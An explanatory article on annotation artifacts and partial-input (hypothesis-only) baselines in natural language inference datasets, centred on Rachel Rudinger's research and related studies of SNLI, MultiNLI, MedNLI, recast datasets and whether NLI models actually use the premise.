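# Rachel Rudinger on annotation artifacts and partial-input baselines in natural language inference

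## Natural language inference datasets and the clues they contain

In natural language inference (NLI), a computer judges whether one text, the hypothesis, is true given another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. Many datasets use three labels. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so it is a contradiction.

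Even this small example seems to require knowing that dogs are animals, that fields are outdoors, and that nothing runs and sits at the same moment. Researchers therefore came to treat NLI as a test of whether a machine understands language. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) collect some of the stronger statements of this view, including Yoav Goldberg's remark that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". But a high score is evidence of understanding only if there is no easier way to get it. When Poliak and colleagues hid the premise from a model, it still did clearly better on six of ten datasets than always guessing the same label would.

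Rachel Rudinger, who co-wrote that paper at Johns Hopkins University, works on natural language understanding and commonsense reasoning. She received her doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2019, according to the University of Maryland's page *Rachel Rudinger*, and joined Maryland's computer science department in 2020 (*Rudinger Brings Expertise in Natural Language Understanding to CLIP Lab*, 2020). Before co-writing that paper, she had found a different fault in the field's most popular dataset. *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) showed that the people who wrote the dataset's hypotheses had put stereotypes into them, most clearly about gender.

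### How crowdworkers wrote the Stanford corpus

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Earlier hand-labelled datasets had at most a few thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network properly. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs. To get that many, Bowman and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

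Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo. The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. (The dog sentences above are the example from the instructions.) The original caption became the premise, each new caption became a hypothesis, and the label came from the box the worker had filled in. About 2,500 people took part. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers labeled the finished pair. At least three of the five people agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. So the labels are mostly sound and are not the source of SNLI's problems.

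"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. This design uses a photo because a worker can usually assume that two sentences describing it are about the same boat.

Each caption yields one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are nearly balanced. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) counts 3,368 entailments among the 9,824 usable pairs in the test set. A program that always answered "entailment" would therefore score 34.3%. The accuracy of always giving the most frequent label is called the majority baseline, and it is the usual floor for judging a model.

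A stricter test is the partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each example. In NLI that part is normally the hypothesis, so the model is called a hypothesis-only model. If the task needs both sentences, this model should score close to the majority baseline. Tsuchiya illustrates why with the sentence "Two children are swimming in the pool," which has no correct label on its own. It follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, and a premise about two women swimming there contradicts it.

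Tsuchiya's hypothesis-only model, a Naive Bayes classifier that does little more than count how often each word appears with each label, scored 63.3% on SNLI. Independently, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words. They also tested fastText on MultiNLI, a later corpus that workers wrote in the same way from more varied sources such as fiction and telephone speech. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a majority baseline of about 35%. Gururangan and colleagues named the cause "annotation artifacts", which are patterns that come from the way people made a dataset and let a model predict the label without the intended reasoning.

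### Words that give the label away

What are these patterns? Poliak and colleagues looked for single words, with a simple ratio:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word's score for a label is the fraction of hypotheses containing that word that have that label. With three balanced labels, a word unrelated to the label would score near 0.33. In SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 108 times and scores 0.88 for contradiction, so about 95 of those 108 hypotheses are contradictions. "Asleep" occurs 43 times and scores 0.91, or about 39 contradictions. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions.

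These counts look small for a corpus of 570,000 pairs, and they are. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, reprinted the list as words from the training set, but that cannot be right. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted the same words in a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs:

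| Word | Score, 2018 list | Count, 2018 list | Score, training sample | Count, training sample | Sample count scaled to 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 0.88 | 108 | 0.84 | 1,747 | 131 |
| Nobody | 1.00 | 52 | 0.93 | 592 | 44 |
| asleep | 0.91 | 43 | 0.83 | 523 | 39 |

The 2018 counts fit a set of about 10,000 pairs, the size of both SNLI's development set and its test set, so they almost certainly come from one of the two. The scores are somewhat less impressive in the larger sample, where "nobody" is a very strong but imperfect clue to contradiction.

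Many workers probably wrote about sleep because most photo captions describe somebody doing something that a sleeping person can't do. In a talk on the work, *Hypothesis Only Models in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues set the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping" beside captions of a woman singing at a piano, a woman laughing at her baby shower and a woman playing Jenga, and it contradicts all three. "Nobody" works in much the same way, since it denies that anyone is in the scene. The photo rule also lets the worker assume that the sleeping woman and the singing woman are the same person.

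A worker with many captions to get through has good reason to use a sentence like that. SNLI's guidance forbade workers to reuse one sentence across many captions, but hundreds of workers could still each think of sleep independently. The talk compares this with a psychology study by McRae and colleagues, in which people list the features of familiar things. Asked about dogs, they say that a dog barks or has a tail. Nobody mentions that a dog is larger than a tulip, though anyone would agree. People who produce text on demand draw on a small part of what they know, and that part is largely the same from person to person.

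If the clues arise because people write hypotheses to fit a label, a dataset made without that step should contain fewer of them. Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE) is a good comparison because it also draws on Flickr photo captions. Its makers formed each hypothesis by simplifying an existing caption, of either the same photo or another one, and people then labelled the pair. The most frequent word on Poliak and colleagues' list of contradiction words for MPE is "sitting", with 88 occurrences and a score of only 0.51, followed by "woman", with 80 occurrences and a score of 0.55. Their hypothesis-only model did no better on MPE than the majority baseline.

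Tsuchiya found the same with SICK, a corpus whose sentences were made by applying hand-written rules to existing ones. The hypothesis-only model and the majority baseline both scored 56.7%. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because SICK has 4,500 training pairs against SNLI's 549,367, and more than half of its labels are neutral. A classifier with so little training data tends to predict the most common label, and Tsuchiya's labelled 4,919 of 4,927 test hypotheses neutral. The MPE word scores are better evidence, since they involve no training.

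Contradictions are the easiest hypotheses to spot, but entailed and neutral hypotheses also contain clues. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They also tend to be short, apparently because some workers just deleted words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word is already in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other labels. Neutral hypotheses are longer because the worker has to add something, often an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose.

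The stereotypes in the 2017 paper are strongest in those additions. Rudinger and colleagues measured which hypothesis words occur with a given premise word more often than chance would predict. In neutral pairs, "gossip" and "husbands" appear disproportionately with captions that mention women, and "supervisors" and "engineers" with captions that mention men. They attribute this to workers falling back on what comes to mind first when they must invent something that only might be true. If so, the same habit would produce both the stereotypes and the give-away words.

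To test how much these clues matter for models that do see the premise, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems fair, although the models were getting something from the premise, since even on examples where the hypothesis had misled a simple classifier, the best one was about twice as accurate as random guessing.

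Deleting the offending examples does not solve the problem either. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. The artifact exists only in the collection, not in any single example. "A woman is sleeping", for instance, does contradict a caption about a woman singing.

### Doctors and language models as writers

Perhaps the problem is hurried amateurs, and more expert writers would do better. MedNLI allows a check. Its premises come from the medical histories of intensive-care patients, and a small team of physicians wrote the hypotheses, again one for each label. Its makers, Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had followed SNLI's procedure and reported that a classifier with no access to the premise scored 61.9. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got 62.6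 with fastText, against a majority baseline of 33.3, and went on to ask what the classifier had picked up. (The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals plain accuracy when every example has exactly one label.)

The clinical patterns they found look a lot like those in SNLI. To write an entailment, a physician replaces a specific term with a broader category, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". For a neutral hypothesis, the physician proposes a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose to explain a patient's confusion. For a contradiction, the physician says the patient is well, with a normal heart rhythm, normal blood sugars or no history of falls. That is nearly always false in intensive care, much as "sleeping" is nearly always false of someone in an action photo.

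Herlihy and Rudinger tested these three habits by tagging the medical concepts in each pair. Of the pairs that fit the "everything is fine" pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The other two patterns predicted the label less reliably. Of the pairs that fit the probable cause pattern, 57.8% were neutral, and of those that fit the broader category pattern, 45.2% were entailments. Herlihy and Rudinger do not blame the physicians, since an expert short of time has good reason to write something correct but trivial. They suggest redesigning the task, for instance by having annotators choose from a set of inferences that would be useful in practice. They doubt that better prompts alone would be enough, because each correction is likely to introduce new artifacts.

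Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger clues to their labels than those written by people. In the preprint *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's instructions, nearly word for word, to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results, using BERT, a pretrained language model much stronger than fastText. This kind of classifier scored 72% on the human-written SNLI hypotheses, compared with 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. Bad labels do not explain the difference, since when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

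The models repeat themselves far more than crowd workers do. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A classifier that uses only ten well-chosen words exceeds 60% accuracy on each of the three machine-written sets, but barely beats the majority baseline on SNLI. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's data (88%) than on the human data (72%), so GPT-4 seems to have used the same patterns as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

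Some of this gap comes from how the datasets were made. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each machine-written set. The workers could see a warning against reusing sentences, but the models handled each caption separately, without access to what they had written for earlier ones. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt and did not filter the output, so the percentages should not be generalized to all language models.

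The prompt may be part of the cause. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that the dog example in SNLI's instructions primed the workers, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick. The example also puts the pets on a couch. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample of the human-written data, "couch" occurs 477 times, and 81% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. In the Mistral-written data, it occurs 2,330 times, and 91% of those hypotheses are contradictions.

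## Predicting the label without the premise

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets with the premise hidden. Only two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain hypotheses that people wrote to fit a label. The other eight help show whether labels are harder to predict from the hypothesis alone when a dataset is made without that step.

Poliak and colleagues claim that interesting cases of inference should depend on both sentences. This condition is necessary (or "at least desired", they add) but not sufficient, and they don't try to define what a machine would have to do to count as understanding language. A dataset on which a hypothesis-only model does badly has passed one test and may still fail others.

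The idea has a precedent. In 2005 Glickman, Dagan and Koppel, whom Poliak and colleagues cite, had proposed that a premise entails a hypothesis if and only if it makes the hypothesis more probable:

P(hypothesis is true | premise) > P(hypothesis is true)

By this definition, nothing entails "Paris is the capital of France", because a reader already believes it and no premise can make it much more likely.

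### Ten datasets with the premise hidden

Poliak and colleagues wanted an ordinary model, so they adapted InferSent, a sentence encoder that came close to the best systems on SNLI at the time. InferSent turns each word into a list of 300 numbers and runs a recurrent neural network over the sentence in both directions. It then keeps the largest value that each of the network's outputs reaches anywhere in the sentence, which gives one long vector per sentence. Normally InferSent does this for both the premise and the hypothesis, then passes the two vectors, their difference and their product to a small classifier. The hypothesis-only version passes only the hypothesis vector. Poliak and colleagues trained a new copy on each dataset.

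They sorted the datasets by where the hypotheses came from. In elicited datasets, people wrote them. In judged datasets, a program paired the sentences and people only chose the labels. In recast datasets, a program converted existing annotations from another task. White, Rastogi and colleagues had used this approach in *Inference is Everything* (2017) to build three NLI datasets cheaply.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Gain |
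|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.28 | 69.00 | +34.72 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 35.45 | 55.52 | +20.07 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.44 | 86.57 | +21.13 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.48 | 61.11 | +3.63 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.26 | 62.61 | +5.35 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.04 | 66.56 | +6.52 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
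| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |

On SNLI the model doubles the majority baseline. In their talk, Poliak and colleagues set these scores beside those of the ordinary InferSent, which reached 84.5 on SNLI and 70.22 on MultiNLI. Seeing the premise is therefore worth about 15 points on each dataset, while the hypothesis alone is worth 35 points over the baseline on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI. (It doesn't follow that the full-input model gets its first 69 points on SNLI in the same way as the hypothesis-only model.)

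The SPR result looks even worse for the dataset, because the hypothesis-only model scored 86.57, above the best published score of any model, 80.6. But that was the only earlier result, and it came from the paper in which White and colleagues introduced the dataset. Rudinger had worked on two of the ten datasets, helping to make JOCI and the annotations behind SPR, and the hypothesis-only model beat the baseline on both.

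### What a gain of zero means

All four datasets with zero gain, not just SICK, may have too little training data, so the zeros don't show that these datasets are free of artifacts. On each of them the model gave every example the same label. They are also the four smallest datasets, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, while every dataset with a gain has at least 25,000. Size separates the two groups much better than the way a dataset was made, since both groups include judged and recast datasets.

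A later experiment shows how misleading such a zero can be. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, trained the same kind of hypothesis-only model on 1,759 pairs derived from VerbNet, a dictionary of verb meanings. It scored 46.00, below the majority baseline of 53.66. When they trained it on a large collection of other NLI data first, and then on the same VerbNet pairs, it scored 68.90. The hypotheses had contained usable clues all along. (Nearly all the published VerbNet accuracies are multiples of 1/164, so the test set probably has 164 pairs and each score is uncertain by several points. A lead of 15 points over the baseline is still too large to put down to luck.)

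The same treatment gave a different result on a set of 6,000 pairs about whether a reviewer liked something. The full-input model rose from 50.00 to 81.00, while the hypothesis-only model stayed around 50. This null result is convincing because the full-input model's gain shows that the extra training worked. The study of ten datasets included no check of this kind. For MPE, the weak link between words and labels also suggests a clean design, but the question is open for the other three.

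DPR comes from a test of pronoun resolution, in which a model must work out what "it" or "they" refers to. White and colleagues kept the original sentence as the premise and replaced the pronoun with one of the two candidates to make the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The bird ate the pie and it died" entails the hypothesis "The bird ate the pie and the bird died" but not "The bird ate the pie and the pie died".

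A reader can reject the second hypothesis without the premise, because pies don't die and the hypothesis repeats everything in the premise except the pronoun. Poliak and colleagues remarked that this design should favour a hypothesis-only model as much as any design could. Yet their model did no better than chance, and neither did White and colleagues' full-input model, which scored 49.5. In his doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Recognizing Textual Entailment for Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Poliak explains that the makers of the original test balanced the grammatical cues so that only knowledge of the world could settle the answer. For instance, a second sentence about the same bird and pie ends "and it was ruined", where "it" refers to the pie.

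So DPR's zero reflects the limited world knowledge in 2018 models. A model with more knowledge of birds and pies could presumably do very well on DPR without the premises. More generally, a hypothesis-only score measures how much one particular model could extract from the hypotheses, and a better model may always extract more.

### Broken grammar and sentient experts

Give-away words explain a good deal of the result on SNLI, but not the gain on FN+, where few common words appear mainly with one label. FN+ tests paraphrase. A program replaced one word of a sentence with a possible synonym, and people rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning remained. White and colleagues counted high-rated replacements as entailed and low-rated ones as not entailed, and dropped those in between. For example, "So our work must continue" counts as entailing "So our labor must continue."

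A bad synonym often damages the grammar as well as the meaning. One sentence in the talk says that Jerusalem remained under the Ottomans' "control" for 400 years. Replace "control" with "supervision" and the sentence still works, but replace it with "regulate" and anyone can see, without the original, that something has gone wrong. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of the correct label and the model's answer, and counted how many were grammatical:

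| Correct label | Model answered "entailed" | Model answered "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 88% | 68% |
| Not entailed | 38% | 20% |

Within each row, the model was more likely to say "entailed" when the sentence was grammatical, but the difference between the rows is much larger. When the four samples are weighted by how often the model gave each answer, about 77% of entailed hypotheses are grammatical, compared with 24% of the others. Calling every grammatical sentence entailed, and ignoring meaning, would therefore be right about 76% of the time. That is well above the model's 62.43% on the same development set, so the model had picked up only part of the link between grammaticality and the label. It is also not far below 80.5%, the best published score of a model that saw both sentences.

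These percentages are rough. White and colleagues earlier judged 77 of 100 random FN+ hypotheses grammatical, while the weighted figures imply about 47%, so the two teams must have applied different standards or drawn different samples. They agree that FN+ is much less grammatical than SNLI, where White and colleagues judged 96 of 100 hypotheses grammatical.

On SPR, the model could use more legitimate clues. The original annotators saw a sentence with a verb and one of its noun phrases highlighted, and rated how likely the thing named was to have certain properties, such as being aware of the event or existing after it. White and colleagues turned these ratings into hypotheses. For example, the premise "He blames imports" does not entail "Imports were sentient" but does entail "Imports existed after the blaming".

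Without any premise, the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient." It failed on phrases like "Some" and "Each side", which could refer to anything. Poliak and colleagues regard this reliance on word meaning as a separate kind of bias. Knowing that experts have minds and campaigns don't is part of understanding language, unlike knowing that Stanford's crowdworkers liked to write about sleep.

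That seems right, but it doesn't make SPR a good test of inference. Under Glickman, Dagan and Koppel's definition, hardly any premise could entail "Experts were sentient", because that hypothesis was nearly certain without a premise. Such an example may test how well a model handles the meaning of "expert", but it can't test whether the model used the premise. The examples with "Some" and "Each side" are more useful for that.

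World knowledge also accounts for less of the SPR gain than the examples suggest. The development set has 16 properties, each in 956 hypotheses, and for many of them one answer is nearly always right. For whether something was stationary during the event, the more common answer is correct 96% of the time. Giving the more common answer for each property would score 74.9 on average, compared with 65.27 for giving the same answer to every hypothesis and 86.21 for the hypothesis-only model. Nearly half of the gain is available without looking at the noun. The rest comes mostly from properties like awareness, where the more common answer is right only 60% of the time and the model reached 89%.

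### Recasting on a larger scale

If hurried writers cause many of the artifacts, one remedy is to build datasets without such writers. Poliak and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for building the Diverse NLI Collection (DNC), along with low cost and the wish to know which kinds of reasoning a model can do. A score on SNLI covers whatever the workers happened to write about, while the DNC has a separate score for each kind of problem. It recasts 13 existing datasets, covering seven phenomena, into 570,459 pairs.

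Most of the hypotheses come from templates. For event factuality, meaning whether an event in a sentence actually took place, the templates are "The [event] happened" and "The [event] did not happen". One premise in Poliak and colleagues' talk on the collection is "I actually forgot to feed my chicken", which entails "The feeding did not happen." The largest event factuality dataset came from Rudinger's own work. She had also led the work on the Winogender sentences, which test whether a system resolves pronouns differently for men and women. These sentences yield only 464 pairs, too few to train on. A full-input model trained on the rest of the collection scored 50.65 on them, about as good as guessing.

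Poliak and colleagues treated the hypothesis-only score as the floor wherever it was higher than the majority baseline. Only the points above that floor count as evidence that a model used the premise.

| Phenomenon or source | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Full-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 321,376 | 50.00 | 91.48 | 92.50 |
| Verb properties (VerbCorner) | 138,648 | 50.00 | 76.82 | 88.60 |
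| Event factuality | 47,720 | 50.00 | 69.14 | 83.07 |
| Relation extraction | 25,132 | 59.53 | 64.78 | 61.89 |
| Puns | 17,546 | 50.00 | 60.36 | 60.36 |
| Sentiment | 6,000 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

The full-input model does best on named entities when compared with the majority baseline, scoring 92.50. But it beats the hypothesis-only baseline by only one point there, compared with almost 14 on event factuality. The model hardly needs a premise to judge the named-entity hypotheses, which have the form "Hong Kong is a location". "Hong Kong" occurs 130 times in the training data and is a location every time. This is the biggest weakness of the DNC as a collection, since 56% of its pairs are about named entities.

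Relation extraction is the task of identifying how two named things are connected, for instance whether a person was born in a place. Here the full-input model did worse than the one without the premise, but by only 22 answers on a test set of 761 examples. The gap reversed after pre-training on the whole DNC, with the full-input model scoring 74.38, against 70.57 without the premise. For this part of the collection, Poliak and colleagues had paid workers to flag ungrammatical hypotheses and removed the worst 2,056 examples. Almost 70% of those were "not entailed", so leaving them in might have reproduced the problem with FN+.

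### Why puns give 60 and reviews give 50

Two identical scores of 60.36 on puns look strange because the labels split evenly. Poliak and colleagues don't explain the number, but it can be worked out from the template. Each source sentence becomes a premise such as "Jorden heard that my skiing skills are really going downhill." That premise appears twice, once with the hypothesis "Jorden heard a pun" and once with "Jorden did not hear a pun". Exactly one of these is entailed, so half of all the labels are "entailed" and the majority baseline is 50%.

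Now suppose that a share q of the source sentences are puns, and that a model without the premise always accepts "heard a pun" and always rejects "did not hear a pun". For every sentence that is a pun it gets both pairs right, and for every other sentence it gets both wrong. Its accuracy is q. The opposite rule scores 1 − q. The names are random and carry no information, so the best possible accuracy without the premise is

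max(q, 1 − q)

which is above 50% unless exactly half of the sentences are puns.

The DNC took its puns from two sources. Yang, Lavie and colleagues (2015), in *Humor Recognition and Humor Anchor Extraction*, matched 2,423 puns with 2,403 ordinary sentences, so their data is almost balanced. Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 7*, had two sets, one with 1,607 puns among 2,250 texts and the other with 1,271 among 1,780, which is 71% in each. The combined data has 5,301 puns in 8,856 texts, or 59.9%. The reported 60.36 is half a point away, well within what a random test split would produce.

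The full-input model's identical score suggests that it had learned the same rule and was not using the jokes. With pre-training on the DNC it scored 93.17, so it could learn to recognise a pun. With the same pre-training, the hypothesis-only model scored 60.02, because the hypotheses contained no further clues to the label.

The sentiment data has the same two-way template ("liked the movie", "did not like the movie"), but *Sentiment Labelled Sentences* (Kotzias, 2015) lists 500 positive and 500 negative sentences for each of its three review sites, which cover movies, products and restaurants. So q is exactly one half for each site, and the formula gives 50%, the reported score. To stop a model from predicting labels better than chance without the premise, a dataset builder has to balance the source sentences, because balancing the final labels has no effect.

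The formula extends to any number of templates. Without the premise, the best a model can do is to give each hypothesis its most frequent label, which yields

best accuracy = Σ P(h) × max P(label | h)

where the sum runs over all the distinct hypotheses h and the maximum is over the labels. VerbCorner is a good illustration because its hypotheses are a handful of fixed sentences, such as "Someone moved from their location", with no blanks to fill. The 76.82 there can't come from any knowledge about the people or things in the premise. It must come from some of those sentences being true, or false, much more often than not. Pre-training left the score at 76.8, as one would expect of a model already at its ceiling.

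An artifact learned from human-written data can also help a model on recast data. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI on recast puns and sentiment, without further training. It scored 60.59 on puns and 50.00 on sentiment, almost exactly what a rule that rejects any sentence containing "not" would score. The model had probably learned that rule from MultiNLI's workers, who had the same job as SNLI's, where negation was a strong clue to contradiction. A full-input model trained on the same data did worse on puns, at 56.04, and on event factuality it scored 54.88, against 66.33 for the hypothesis-only model. Poliak and colleagues took the poor transfer as a sign that MultiNLI may not test these kinds of reasoning at all.

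Two years later, when extensions had brought the DNC to more than a million examples, Poliak set out the goals of recasting again in his thesis. He still listed low cost and insight into distinct kinds of reasoning, but no longer listed limiting bias.

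## Whether models that can ignore the premise do so

The 2018 results showed that hypothesis-only models score well on some datasets, which means a model can answer much of those datasets without the premise. It doesn't follow that a full-input model trained on them ignores the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) point out in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They say the suggestion that such datasets may produce models unable to reason came from the 2018 papers, including the one Rudinger co-wrote.

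Srikanth and Rudinger start from a thought experiment in which someone learns the task from examples full of give-away words. If the premises are hidden, the learner can only learn those words, but if the premises are shown, the learner may learn to do the task properly. In their talk, they use invented scores of 87% without the premises and 92% with them. The learner who sees the premises may have got all 92 points by reading both sentences, even though the five-point gap makes it look as if the premise hardly matters to that learner.

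This shows only that a full-input model might use the premise. A person usually knows what the task is meant to be, while training pushes a neural network towards any pattern that yields the right label. Researchers therefore have to test whether the network uses the premise.

### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models ignore the premise when they can, using SNLI and δ-NLI, a dataset that Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2020 for the related task of defeasible NLI. Each δ-NLI example starts from a neutral pair, such as the premise "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant" and the hypothesis "He is eating food". A third sentence, the update, makes the hypothesis more likely (a strengthener) or less likely (a weakener). "He is browsing a menu" is a weakener, since people usually put the menu away before they eat. Crowdworkers wrote the updates to fit a label, so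 δ-NLI has artifacts too. A model given only the update beats the majority baseline by 15 points.

The first experiment compared two copies of RoBERTa-base, a fairly small pretrained language model. One was trained on complete examples, and the other was given only the hypothesis (in SNLI) or the update (in δ-NLI). The partial-input model scored 0.70 on SNLI and the full-input model 0.91. On δ-SNLI, the part of δ-NLI built from SNLI pairs, the scores were 0.65 and 0.82. The full-input model also tended to be more confident in the correct label.

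The extra 21 points of accuracy on SNLI must come from the premise. The dispute is about the other 70, which the hypothesis alone was enough to achieve. A model could rely on give-away words in the hypothesis wherever they occur and use the premise only when there are none.

For the second experiment, Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 test examples by hand, half from each dataset. They kept the sentence with the suspected artifact and changed its context so that a different label became correct. One SNLI hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." It contradicts the original premise, in which the girl is walking an ox in a green field. The edited premise entails it, because she now sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara. In δ-SNLI they edited the hypothesis and kept the update. For example, the update "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely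 that a concert is at night, but more likely that it is during the day.

A model that uses only the hypothesis gives both versions of the ox example the same label. If that label was correct before the edit, it is wrong afterwards, so the model should score zero on examples like this.

The selection rule weakens this slightly. Srikanth and Rudinger chose from examples that the partial-input RoBERTa, a fastText classifier, or both had labelled correctly. The fastText classifier sees the full input, but only as single words and runs of up to four words. Where only fastText had been right, RoBERTa's original guess from the hypothesis was wrong, and the edit could have made it right. They don't report how often this happened. FastText scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the edited δ-SNLI ones, well below random guessing, so the edits had not introduced easy new word clues.

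The full-input RoBERTa did much better. Its accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 examples in each cell, was:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

On δ-SNLI the model scored 0.76 when a weakener became a strengthener and 0.75 the other way round. Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model was "consistently" above 70% on edited examples, but the 0.42 is below that. Overall accuracy on the edited SNLI examples is about 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the ordinary test set. The true drop is probably larger, because the edited examples came from the easier part of the test set and the accuracies are the best of five training runs.

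People found the edited examples difficult too. One author edited each example and the other labelled it without seeing the intended answer. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on δ-SNLI. If the labels were about equally common, they agreed on roughly 85% of the SNLI examples and 88% of the δ-SNLI examples. The model's 73% on SNLI should be compared with that 85%. Some labels are debatable. In one edited pair, a girl enjoying food at her favourite restaurant is labelled as contradicting "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant."

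The most informative number in the table is the 0.42 the model scored when the edit made a hypothesis written to be neutral true. In these cases it often still answered "neutral". The model could usually recognize entailment, since it scored 0.90 when the hypothesis had started as a contradiction. It could also abandon "neutral", since it scored 0.78 when the edit made a neutral hypothesis false. The details that workers typically add to neutral hypotheses may have led the model to answer "neutral" despite the new premise. But the new premise also has to support every added detail, which makes these examples harder for any reader. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

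So "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger are more careful in their discussion, where they say that the models overcome artifacts "in many, but not all, cases". The evidence comes from one small model and from edits that Srikanth and Rudinger made themselves, but it is enough to refute the idea that training on SNLI leaves a model unable to use the premise. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", because a high score shows that a full-input model might be ignoring the premise but can't show that it is. They also say that using the premise is necessary but not sufficient for inference.

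### Swapping in a random premise

Hand editing limits the size of such a test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated it by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should now change its answer. The share of cases in which it does is its attentiveness. (Examples that the model first called neutral don't count.)

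They checked 50 of the new pairs from each dataset by hand. In MultiNLI the label should have changed in all 50, but in SNLI "neutral" was correct for only 70%, so they dropped SNLI. This happened because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo. A man pointing at a chalkboard and a person hiking with a big bag are then assumed to be the same person, so the sentences contradict each other.

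On MultiNLI, attentiveness was far from perfect:

| Model | Accuracy, base size | Attentiveness, base size | Accuracy, large size | Attentiveness, large size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5 | 74.6 | 86.3 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa | 86.8 | 73.4 | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 90.0 | 78.8 | 91.3 | 68.6 |
| T5 | 85.8 | 81.3 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1 | 81.8 | 90.4 | 77.1 |

In five of the six families, the larger model is more accurate and less attentive. In the sixth, T5-1.1, the larger model is more attentive, but only because the base version barely learned the task. The base version scored 60.9, against 56.4 for a copy trained on hypotheses alone. Its attentiveness was 46.9, and it is the only model here that comes close to ignoring the premise altogether.

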